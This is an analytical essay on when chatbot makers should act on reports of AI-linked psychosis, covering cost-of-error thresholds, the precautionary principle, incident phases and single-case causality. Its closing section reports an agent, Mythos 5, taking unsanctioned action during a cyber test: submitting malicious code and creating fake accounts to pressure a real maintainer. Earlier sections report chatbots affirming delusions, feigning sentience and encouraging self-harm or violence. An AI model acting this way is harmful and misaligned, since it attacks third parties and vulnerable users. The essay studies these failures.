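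At ChatGPT's scale, even a very rare effect could harm many people. Doubt about the catalyst role also doesn't extend to the other roles a chatbot might play. Torous thinks chatbots more often amplify delusions that a person already has, and a company whose product worsens an existing illness has still harmed that person. He told Time that a chatbot alone was unlikely to induce psychosis in someone with no other risk factors, but added that people may not know they have such risks.

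Two other psychiatrists, Hudon and Stip, also decline to make causal claims in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025), where they call the evidence preliminary. Torous also co-wrote a short article in *World Psychiatry*, *Do generative AI chatbots increase psychosis risk?* (Keshavan, Torous and Yassin, 2026). A later review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, summarises the article as a warning about underrecognised risks. According to that summary, chatbots may reinforce existing psychotic beliefs, and patients should use them only with safeguards and under a clinician's supervision.

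Torous has doubts about what the cases prove, but he evidently doesn't think that developers should wait for proof before they improve their products. The Medscape article that Awesome Capital copied reports no solid evidence that chatbots cause new psychosis, but it also reports his view that the early cases warrant immediate attention. In November 2025 he told a congressional subcommittee that AI companies have little incentive to invest in safety unless Congress requires it.

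### Who holds the data

A company that asks for rates before it acts usually controls much of the data needed to calculate them. Only the company knows how many people use its chatbot for hours at a time, how old they are, and how often its filters detect delusions. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, such figures either don't exist or aren't public. They could attempt their self-harm estimate because OpenAI chose to publish a few percentages. As of May 2026, there were no equivalent figures for Google's Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

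*Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI* (2025), submitted to Congress, describes his team's research on why some people develop psychotic-like reactions or take their own lives after extended chatbot use. Torous wrote that the research's impact was limited "without data from AI companies". At the same hearing, Pallone (2025), a Democratic congressman, complained that a lack of transparency made chatbots difficult for researchers and policymakers to study.

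If the absence of a rate is a reason to leave a product alone, the company that makes it benefits from never publishing the figures. A company may withhold them in good faith, because conversations about suicide are extremely private, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting its users' privacy or itself.

The argument for rates can still hold despite this objection if companies must share data during the wait. Torous suggested that Congress support ways for companies to share data securely with regulators and researchers, which would not require them to publish any conversations. Usage data alone would not be enough, and Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. In the invented example, the company could give independent researchers its figures on heavy use within weeks and ask patients for permission to link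 their logs to their records. A company that refused would have a weak claim to more time, because it would be relying on a gap in the evidence that it had chosen not to fill.

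## The view that the threshold should depend on the costs of error

A company that has shared its data still has to run its chatbot while it waits for researchers to analyse them. If it set a separate threshold for each measure it could take, the same five reports might justify a new system prompt without coming close to justifying the chatbot's withdrawal.

### Where the threshold comes from

The calculation needs three quantities. The probability that the signal is real, meaning that the chatbot does cause the harm, is p. The cost of the measure is C, which people bear whether or not the signal is real. The harm that the measure would avert if the signal is real is H. A company that acts pays C for certain and averts H with probability p, so its expected net gain is:

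pH − C

This is positive when:

p > C/H

The action threshold is the ratio C/H, so it is low when a measure costs little and the harm is grave. If a measure costs more than the harm it could avert, the threshold is above 100%, and the company should not take the measure even if the chatbot is certainly the cause.

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to decide whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out a threshold for treatment in the 1970s. In the version given by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is higher than:

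harm of treating a healthy patient ÷ (harm of treating a healthy patient + net benefit of treating a sick one)

For the chatbot, the harm of acting on a false alarm is C. The net benefit of acting on a real signal is H − C, because the company still pays for the measure. The two add up to H, so the doctors' formula reduces to C/H.

German drug law follows the same reasoning without the formula. In 1970, the West German court that heard the criminal case over thalidomide (sold there as Contergan) concluded that drug makers could not wait for scientific proof of causation, since patients might be harmed in the meantime. Osimani, Russo and Williamson (2011), in *Scientific Evidence and the Law*, explain that the German Medicines Act of 1976 therefore requires only a "well-founded suspicion" that a drug's harmful effects exceed a tolerable level. A weaker suspicion is enough when the suspected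 harm is graver. Companies and regulators should also act sooner if the harm is irreversible or frequent, and later if patients badly need the drug and have no alternative. Severity, irreversibility and frequency all raise H, while the patients' need for the drug raises C.

However, the law does not specify how strong the suspicion has to be. Osimani and colleagues found no practical or formal rule for setting the threshold, and they thought that late withdrawals of several drugs showed that one was needed.

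### A worked example

Suppose the company with the five reports measures everything in units of one severe harm, such as a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital. Before the reports arrived, it would have given a 5% chance that its chatbot had a fault of this kind. (The record of early case reports about drugs and devices can help in choosing this figure.) After reading the transcripts, it judges that such evidence is four times likelier if the chatbot causes harm than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by four:

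5 : 95 becomes 20 : 95

p = 20 ÷ (20 + 95) = 17.4%

The signal is still probably not real, with odds of nearly five to one against it.

The company then considers two measures, each for the next 26 weeks. It estimates that a real fault would cause 40 severe harms in that time, far fewer than the 50 episodes a month in the earlier illustration. A new system prompt that instructs the chatbot not to affirm delusions would avert half of them, so H = 20. The prompt would also make the chatbot interrupt some healthy users who are writing fiction or discussing religion, and the company puts that cost at C = 2. Withdrawal would avert all 40 harms but take the chatbot away from 300 million people, some of whom rely on it, at a cost of C = 30. The thresholds are:

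Prompt change: 2 ÷ 20 = 10%

Withdrawal: 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

Since p is 17.4%, the company should change the prompt but not withdraw the chatbot. Changing the prompt has an expected net benefit equivalent to preventing 0.174 × 20 − 2 = 1.48 severe harms. Withdrawing the chatbot has an expected net loss equivalent to causing about 23 severe harms.

The total losses, counting both the harm that continues and the cost of the measure, are as follows:

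| | Loss if the signal is real | Loss if it is not | Expected loss at p = 17.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | 6.96 |
| Change the prompt | 22 | 2 | 5.48 |
| Withdraw the chatbot | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Two more pieces of evidence, each independent and as strong as the first, would raise p to 46% and then 77%, which is past the 75% threshold. The company should still not withdraw the chatbot if the prompt change is available, because the prompt change leads to a smaller loss (22 against 30) even when the signal is certainly real. The 75% threshold applies only when the alternative to withdrawal is doing nothing. Going from the prompt change to withdrawal would avert another 20 harms at an additional cost of 28. A company that uses this method therefore has to compare each measure with the milder ones as well as with inaction.

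The threshold also has to allow for measures that might not work. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends the medical threshold to treatments that sometimes fail. If the new prompt has only a 50% chance of working, it averts 10 harms on average instead of 20. Its threshold then doubles to 20%, and a probability of 17.4% is no longer enough. The company could reduce this uncertainty within days by replaying the reported conversations with the new prompt.

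### When a test is worth waiting for

The calculation so far assumes that the company must decide now and will learn nothing more. Suppose instead that a test would establish in two weeks whether the signal is real. The case for waiting then depends on whether the company can recover the cost of acting.

Take a measure with the same C and H as the prompt change, but whose whole cost falls at once, such as a public warning. If the company issues the warning now, the expected net gain is the same as before. If it waits, it issues the warning only if the test confirms the signal, and then averts harm for 24 weeks instead of 26:

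Acting now: 0.174 × 20 − 2 = 1.48

Waiting: 0.174 × (20 × 24/26 − 2) = 2.86

Waiting is worth almost twice as much. It allows an expected 0.27 severe harms but saves an expected 1.65, because the signal is probably not real and waiting would then spare the company a needless warning.

The result changes if the cost builds up week by week and stops when the company reverses the measure, as it roughly would with a system prompt. The company can then act now, run the test, and restore the old prompt after two weeks if the chatbot turns out not to be at fault:

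Acting now while testing: 0.174 × (20 − 2) − 0.826 × 2 × 2/26 = 3.00

Waiting: 0.174 × (20 − 2) × 24/26 = 2.89

The advantage of acting is small because the test takes only two weeks, and it would grow if the test took longer. For a fully reversible measure, the possibility of a test doesn't change the threshold. In each week of testing, the measure costs 2/26 and averts an expected p × 20/26, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above 10%.

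By contrast, the company should issue the warning without testing only if p is above about 57%, the point at which the harm it expects during the two weeks equals the expected cost of a needless warning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes the same choice for a doctor, with two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and in between should test first and treat according to the result. If the company's test is free, the lower threshold is zero. If the test costs 0.5 units, perhaps because it takes clinicians away from other work, the thresholds for the warning are about 3% and 42%.

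The length of the test also matters. With p at 17.4%, the company should delay the warning for a test that takes up to about 12 weeks, but issue it at once if the test would take longer. A replay takes days, whereas a study of illness among users could take years. The value of waiting is therefore a good reason to run quick tests before taking an irreversible measure, but it gives little reason to postpone every measure until there are reliable rates of illness.

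Real tests are seldom decisive, and a test is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision. If a test could move p only from 17% to 12% or 25%, the prompt change would be justified either way. Measures are also seldom perfectly reversible. Some users may leave while the new prompt is in place and not come back. Changing the prompt can destroy evidence too, since nobody can observe how the old version would have behaved with new users, so the company should keep a copy of the old prompt for replays.

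### The precautionary principle as a rival rule

The best-known alternative to this kind of calculation is the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) arranges its versions from weak to strong. The Rio Declaration, a weak version that governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, covers any threat to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity.

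Under the Rio wording, the company could not use a lack of proof as an excuse for leaving the chatbot's prompt alone. The C/H threshold has the same effect, since it is far below certainty for a measure with a small C. The company would have to show that the chatbot was not causing psychosis under the Wingspread wording, which it could hardly do because thousands of its users would have a first episode every month even without the chatbot.

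Sunstein does not object to the weak versions, but he rejects a strong version that demands strict regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that such a rule is more useless than overcautious, because regulation carries its own risks, so the rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, slow approval of new medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who need them. Some researchers suspected that certain antidepressants slightly raised the risk of breast cancer, but patients who avoided them would have faced the risks of untreated depression. Strict limits on arsenic could make public water so expensive that people would dig private wells, which might contain even more arsenic.

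Each measure against the chatbot could cause harm too. If the company withdrew it, some people who use it to cope with loneliness or distress would have nobody to talk to. A clumsy prompt might end a conversation just when a suicidal user had begun to open up. A strong precautionary rule would therefore forbid both taking these measures and doing nothing.

But the risks on each side can differ greatly in size. To justify keeping an old prompt, a company has to estimate how many people the new one might hurt and how badly, not just point out that it might also hurt someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also shows that the Wingspread text requires decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action, which makes it less one-sided than the strong version.

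For weak versions of the precautionary principle, Sunstein recommends matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. For hydrogen fuel, the OECD likewise rejects a yes-or-no decision about precaution in favour of a stepwise approach. A developer could do much the same by setting separate thresholds for investigating, warning and restricting. Osimani and colleagues go further and treat the precautionary principle as a case of maximising expected utility, which would make it an application of the threshold view rather than a rival to it.

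Some philosophers argue that when nobody can estimate p, a decision-maker should instead use "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst losses are 40 for doing nothing, 22 for the prompt change and 30 for withdrawal, so maximin also selects the prompt change. But if the worst loss from withdrawal were 21 instead of 30, maximin would select withdrawal, even if the chance that the chatbot was at fault were one in a million.

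The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids such results by applying maximin only under certain conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, and the threats must be realistic. The options that maximin rules out must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the decision-makers must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The company might meet the condition about probabilities, because its 5% is little better than a guess. It would not meet the condition about gains, because many of the 300 million users would care a great deal about losing the chatbot. Maximin fits better when a precaution takes away almost nothing that anyone values, but C is then so low that the threshold rule would usually lead to the same decision.

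### Matching responses to phases

Regulators who follow hundreds of kinds of AI harm can't easily estimate p, C and H for each. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose a simpler system modelled on the control of epidemics. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, so health agencies classified the situation into broad phases and tied different measures to each. The proposal defines six phases for a type of AI incident:

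1. No evidenced occurrence. Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has detected one.
2. Rare occurrence. Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated. Incidents are growing faster than use, and there are no effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated. The rate has settled at a persistently high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated. Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
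6. Rare and mitigated. Incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls are working.

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working. The responses range from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting, audits and sustained enforcement. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a regulator with limited staff may need only to scan passively for new developments in the first two phases, but should investigate immediately during rapid expansion and the unmitigated endemic phase.

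They want experts to decide which phase a harm is in, rather than have a count of incidents change the phase automatically. Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars, whose collisions companies must report in California. They took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the press, and used a statistical procedure to assign a phase to each month. They then applied the same rules to the official collision reports. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

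A count of press reports can rise while collisions fall. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, collisions involving its cars fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the average level of incidents in the press-based database rose because of the extra coverage. An automatic trigger tied to that database could have led to tighter controls when the cars were already off the road.

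Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports themselves and, without using the official data, identified three turning points: the first incident involving the robotaxi company Waymo in 2016, Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022, and its exit in 2023. This is modest support for expert judgement, because they read the reports after the events and did not test an independent panel. They also acknowledge that their reading revealed changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

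Their analysis of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) gives another reason not to leave the decision to a formula. The six-phase rules classed the period since March 2022 as endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues labelled it "unmitigated" instead, because nobody had shown that any outside measure had lastingly reduced the risk. Under their scheme, only the unmitigated phase calls for an immediate investigation. Experts need discretion to correct a label like this, but the same discretion would let a lenient panel choose a label that doesn't call for one. The scheme also has no equivalent of the "unclassifiable" category that Mengesha and colleagues use.

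The larger difficulty for someone who cares about the costs of error is that the statistical method ignores severity, although the definitions of the phases mention it. A harmless demonstration video counts as much as a fraud worth millions. The first death linked to a chatbot would probably fall under "rare occurrence", for which the suggested response is passive scanning. Under the threshold rule, a death raises H and may justify a low-cost measure at once. Abraham and colleagues allow for fixed safety rules to protect vulnerable people, and they propose reporting deadlines as short as 24 hours for the most severe incidents. But they leave to future research how to set triggers that balance the social costs of false positives and false negatives, which is the problem C/H addresses.

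### How far to trust the numbers

The company in the example had to guess every input, and moderate changes to the guesses would alter its decision. If the transcripts were only twice as likely with a real fault as without one, p would be 9.5%, just below the 10% threshold for changing the prompt. If the fault caused 50 severe harms a month, as in the earlier illustration, it would cause about 300 over 26 weeks. The threshold would then be 1.3% for a prompt change that averted half of them and 10% for withdrawal, both well below the company's 17.4%. But going from the prompt change to withdrawal would require a probability of 19%, so the choice between the two would be close.

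Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have not widely adopted the threshold model, because its results often seem implausibly far from the point at which real doctors treat. They suggest that one reason is that people don't always choose the option with the highest expected value, and may, for instance, be trying to avoid regret. They also suggest that users of the model may count the same harm twice, by using an outcome such as a blood clot both to define the disease and to measure the damage it does. The company would make a similar mistake if it defined p as the chance that a user becomes psychotic and then multiplied it by an H that already allowed for how few users do. It should use p only for the chance that the fault exists, and H for the total harm the fault would do.

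Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the trade-off, though. A company that changes its product after any severe case is acting as if its threshold were close to zero, and one that waits for a confirmed rate is acting as if it were very high. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people challenge them and shows which guesses affect the decision. In the original example, the company doesn't need to know p to choose between the prompt change and withdrawal, so it would do better to spend its time finding out whether the new prompt works. Measuring the costs of past mistaken actions would make C less of a guess.

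Putting everyone's losses on a single scale is harder to defend. Suppose the new prompt slightly annoys all 300 million users. Setting C at 2 then implies that one severe harm is as bad as 150 million annoyances. If the company thought 10 million annoyances were as bad as one severe harm, C would be 30, which is more than the 20 harms the prompt could avert. The company would then keep the old prompt even if it knew the chatbot was making people psychotic. Many people would see this as proof that the method had gone wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one response, that some outcomes are too bad for any number of smaller gains to outweigh. But a company that applied this strictly could never keep a useful feature that carried any risk of death.

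In medicine, the patient can often decide how to weigh the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this weighting, and a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has twice the threshold. This works because the same person stands to gain or lose from the treatment. With a chatbot, the person who loses a useful feature is usually not the person who would have become psychotic, so neither one's preferences can decide for both. In a related objection to Sunstein's cost-benefit tests, a reviewer of his *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that market figures for total risks, benefits and costs are not enough to show that a regulation has failed.

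The company also has an interest in the answer. If it raised its estimate of C from 2 to 4, the threshold for the prompt change would rise to 20%, and it could leave the chatbot unchanged while claiming to have followed the rule. It could reach the higher estimate by counting its own lost revenue as a cost, or by describing users' irritation as more serious. The European Commission's guidance on precaution puts the protection of health ahead of economic considerations. Sunstein objects that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage people's health. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the company should decide how much its revenue counts.

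An outside body, such as a regulator or a panel that includes patients and clinicians, could set the values of C for common measures before any case arises, and list the company's revenue separately from the losses to users. The body would need access to the company's test results, because the company would know more than anyone else about what a prompt change does to its product. When the father's letter arrived, the company would have to estimate p and H and show its reasoning, but it could not adjust C to avoid a measure it disliked.

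## Can a single case show that an AI system caused harm?

The company in the worked example estimated a 17.4% probability that its chatbot causes psychosis in some users. The psychiatrist who sent one of the five reports has a narrower question, whether the chatbot caused her own patient's illness. Drug safety staff answer such questions with a causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely a medicine is to have caused the harm in one case.

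### How assessors judge a suspected drug reaction

Most assessments rely on four kinds of evidence. The harm has to begin after the patient took the drug, at an interval that makes sense for that drug. The assessor also looks for other causes, such as an underlying illness or another medicine. The other two kinds of evidence come from dechallenge, which means stopping the drug to see whether the harm fades, and rechallenge, which means resuming it to see whether the harm returns. If a rash appears two days after a patient starts an antibiotic, clears when she stops, and comes back a year later when another doctor prescribes the same antibiotic, coincidence is a poor explanation.

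In 1981 C. A. Naranjo and colleagues in Toronto turned this reasoning into a questionnaire. It has ten questions, and each answer adds or subtracts up to two points, for a total between −4 and 13. A drug that scores 9 or more is classed as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 a "probable" one, 1 to 4 a "possible" one, and 0 or less a "doubtful" one.

The World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala (the UMC) sort cases into categories without scoring them by points. For a "certain" link, the timing must fit, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the event must fade plausibly after the patient stops taking the drug. The event must also be a recognisable kind of drug reaction, and the assessor may want a rechallenge, which means giving the drug again. A "probable" link needs no rechallenge, but other causes must be unlikely and the response to stopping the drug must be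 reasonable. A link is "possible" if the timing fits but a disease or another drug could also explain the event, and "unlikely" if the timing is wrong and there are other plausible explanations. Two other categories cover reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess.

Both tools are awkward to apply to chatbots. A chatbot leaves nothing to measure in the blood, and there is no obvious placebo for a conversation. A responsible doctor would not send a recovered patient back to a chatbot to see whether her delusions return, so a rechallenge happens only if she goes back on her own.

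### Anecdotes that need no confirmation

Doctors usually treat a case report as weak evidence that needs a proper study behind it. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argued that some reports are convincing on their own, even without a dechallenge. They described four types:

1. The drug is physically part of the injury. A laboratory can analyse a kidney stone and find that it consists mostly of indinavir, an HIV drug.
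2. The location or pattern of the injury points to the drug. Some cancer drugs damage the surrounding tissue when they leak from a vein.
3. A test can reproduce the injury. If a drug seems to make a patient's skin react to sunlight, doctors can apply it to small patches of skin, expose some of them to ultraviolet light, and compare the results.
4. The product contained the germ that infected the patient. This can happen with live vaccines such as BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine.

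Even here an assessor can wrongly blame the drug. A kidney stone that contains only a little of the drug may have started forming without it, which would make the drug an "innocent bystander". Aronson and Hauben also accepted that proof in one patient does not show how common the reaction is.

When a chatbot contributes to psychosis, it leaves no physical trace in the patient. *His psychosis was a mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes what is probably the nearest thing to an exception. A 60-year-old man arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then developed hallucinations. He had bromide poisoning from a health experiment he had begun after consulting ChatGPT. Doctors can measure bromide in the blood, so they can be confident about what made him psychotic. But a blood test can't show what ChatGPT told him, or whether he would have tried the experiment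 anyway.

A conversation log can sometimes identify the source of a harm, much as a laboratory test can identify a vaccine as the source of an infection. Suppose a patient believes in a secret organisation, and the log shows that the chatbot invented the organisation's name. The chatbot is then the source of that part of the delusion, although the patient might still have become deluded about something else without the chatbot.

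### Two patients with psychosis

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD who had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for these conditions. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she started using GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. She wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

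Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and she began using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she spent three more days in hospital.

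This looks like a positive dechallenge followed by a positive rechallenge. But her sleep and three medicines changed at around the same times as her chatbot use, and any of these changes might have contributed to both the recovery and the relapse. By the relapse, Ms A had also switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues report that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They acknowledge that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental, but they concluded from the logs that ChatGPT had helped her delusions to form in the first episode.

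The case of the Danish man who thought he could protect Europe from American tariffs had fewer competing explanations. According to *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, he became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, and his doctors found no drug use or physical illness. He first used ChatGPT for his master's thesis and gradually moved on to personal matters, which suggests that his use began before his illness. But some of the heavy use in the later weeks could have been an early symptom, since people who are becoming manic often sleep less and talk more. First manic episodes are also fairly common in people in their twenties. There was no clean dechallenge either, because ChatGPT was still confirming his beliefs while staff on the ward treated him with benzodiazepines, and he recovered gradually after he went home.

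One reasonable way to score the two cases on the Naranjo scale, with 0 for anything unknown or inapplicable, is:

| Question | Points for yes / no | Ms A | Danish man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the harm begin after exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return on resuming? | +2 / −1 | +2 | 0 |
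| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 / +2 | −1 | −1 or +2 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to a similar product before? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **1 or 4** |

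Both cases score as "possible". The range for the Danish man depends on whether stress alone could have made him ill. Ms A's score is at least as debatable. An assessor who counted her psychiatric examination as objective evidence would give her 5 points, which is "probable". One who gave no credit for the muddled dechallenge and rechallenge would give her 1. Both cases would probably also be "possible" in the WHO-UMC system, because other drugs could explain Ms A's illness and nobody can separate the Danish man's recovery from his treatment.

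Cases like Ms A's may be common. *Machine Madness* (2025), for instance, describes a patient whose psychotic symptoms were related to frequent use of AI at work, but who also had a substance-induced psychosis. Pierre and colleagues share Torous's concern that press reports may miss such factors.

### What would have happened without the chatbot

"Possible" is a vague verdict, partly because a chatbot can contribute to an illness in several ways. The four roles that Torous and his colleagues distinguish (catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object) are more precise. Each suggests a different answer to what would have happened without the chatbot.

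If the chatbot was a catalyst, the person would have stayed well without it, at least for the time being. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that this is "very hard to prove". If it was an amplifier, the person would have been less ill without it. Torous's example is a patient who is managing a mental illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night and cuts them off from other people. If it was a co-author, the person might have been just as ill without it but might not have acted on the illness. The Gazette's example is a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his belief that he was an assassin. If the chatbot was only the object, as when someone who is developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers, taking it away probably wouldn't have stopped the illness.

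ChatGPT may have been a catalyst in the Danish man's case, but it may also have been his co-author, since he contacted several politicians about his ideas. It could also have been a catalyst in Ms A's first episode. In her second, she believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone, which made it at least partly the object. One patient can therefore need two labels, and the catalyst label, which matters most to a developer, is the hardest to justify.

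The causal question has two separate parts, whether the system misbehaved and whether it changed the outcome. A chatbot may affirm the delusions of someone who would have been just as ill without it. Another may answer every message sensibly and still contribute to an illness, because a user prone to mania stays up all night talking to it.

### Whether the system misbehaved

Transcripts are the obvious evidence of misbehaviour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, some reached through a support group and some after press coverage. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots did and had a Gemini model apply them to every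 message. On a sample of 560 messages that the researchers also labelled, the model agreed with the majority of them 77.9% of the time.

The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another. The researchers also checked by hand every message that the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the 69 messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. The paper again gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence after the other 82, 33.3% and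 17%.

This is good evidence that chatbots misbehaved in these conversations, but much weaker evidence that they made people ill. The researchers had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and they excluded logs without signs of delusion, so sycophancy might be just as common in long conversations that end harmlessly. They found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but they accept that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Dupré (2026) reported that Jared Moore, who led the research, said chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

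A controlled test can show whether a model treats psychotic users differently from others. In a March 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* study, Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and paired them with 79 neutral statements of similar length and language. They entered all 158 into GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT. Two clinicians then independently rated how appropriate each of the 474 replies was. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for neutral ones in the free version, and nine times as high in GPT-5 Auto. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, gives 26 for the free version.

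These factors multiply the odds that a reply falls short of appropriate, not the risk. Suppose that 5% of replies to neutral prompts fell short, which is odds of 1 to 19. The share of replies to psychotic prompts that fell short would then be about 69% with a factor of 43, about 58% with a factor of 26, and about 32% with a factor of nine. The disagreement between the two news reports therefore matters less than it seems to, because either figure would be alarming.

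The comparison between versions is less certain. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that the versions' confidence intervals overlapped, although GPT-5 did better than the free product in a direct analysis. The test also used isolated statements that researchers had written for it (The Washington Times, 2026), while real patients may talk to a chatbot for weeks. Each version answered each prompt only once, so the results can't show whether a prompt that got a bad reply would always get one or only sometimes.

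### Replaying an incident

A replay can make that distinction because it gives the model many attempts at the same conversation or task. The most thorough example so far involves an AI agent rather than a chatbot. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its model Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures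 in AISI’s incident* (2026) confirms that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas" in the transcript, so it may have attacked only because it mistook real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work it was relying on. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

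If the mistake had caused the attack, correcting it should have made attacks less frequent. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers separately asked the model about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. It mostly stopped only when they also added an explicit section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. Whether or not they are right, someone who had read only the transcript could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the mistake caused the attack.

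They also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5 did. The newer models' lower rates might therefore mean that they behave better or only that they recognise tests more often.

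A chatbot company could apply the same method to the father's transcripts. It could restore the exact model and system prompt, replay the conversation up to a troubling reply, and generate the next reply a few hundred times to see whether the troubling one was rare or typical. It could then remove earlier messages or change the system prompt to find out what makes the bad reply more likely.

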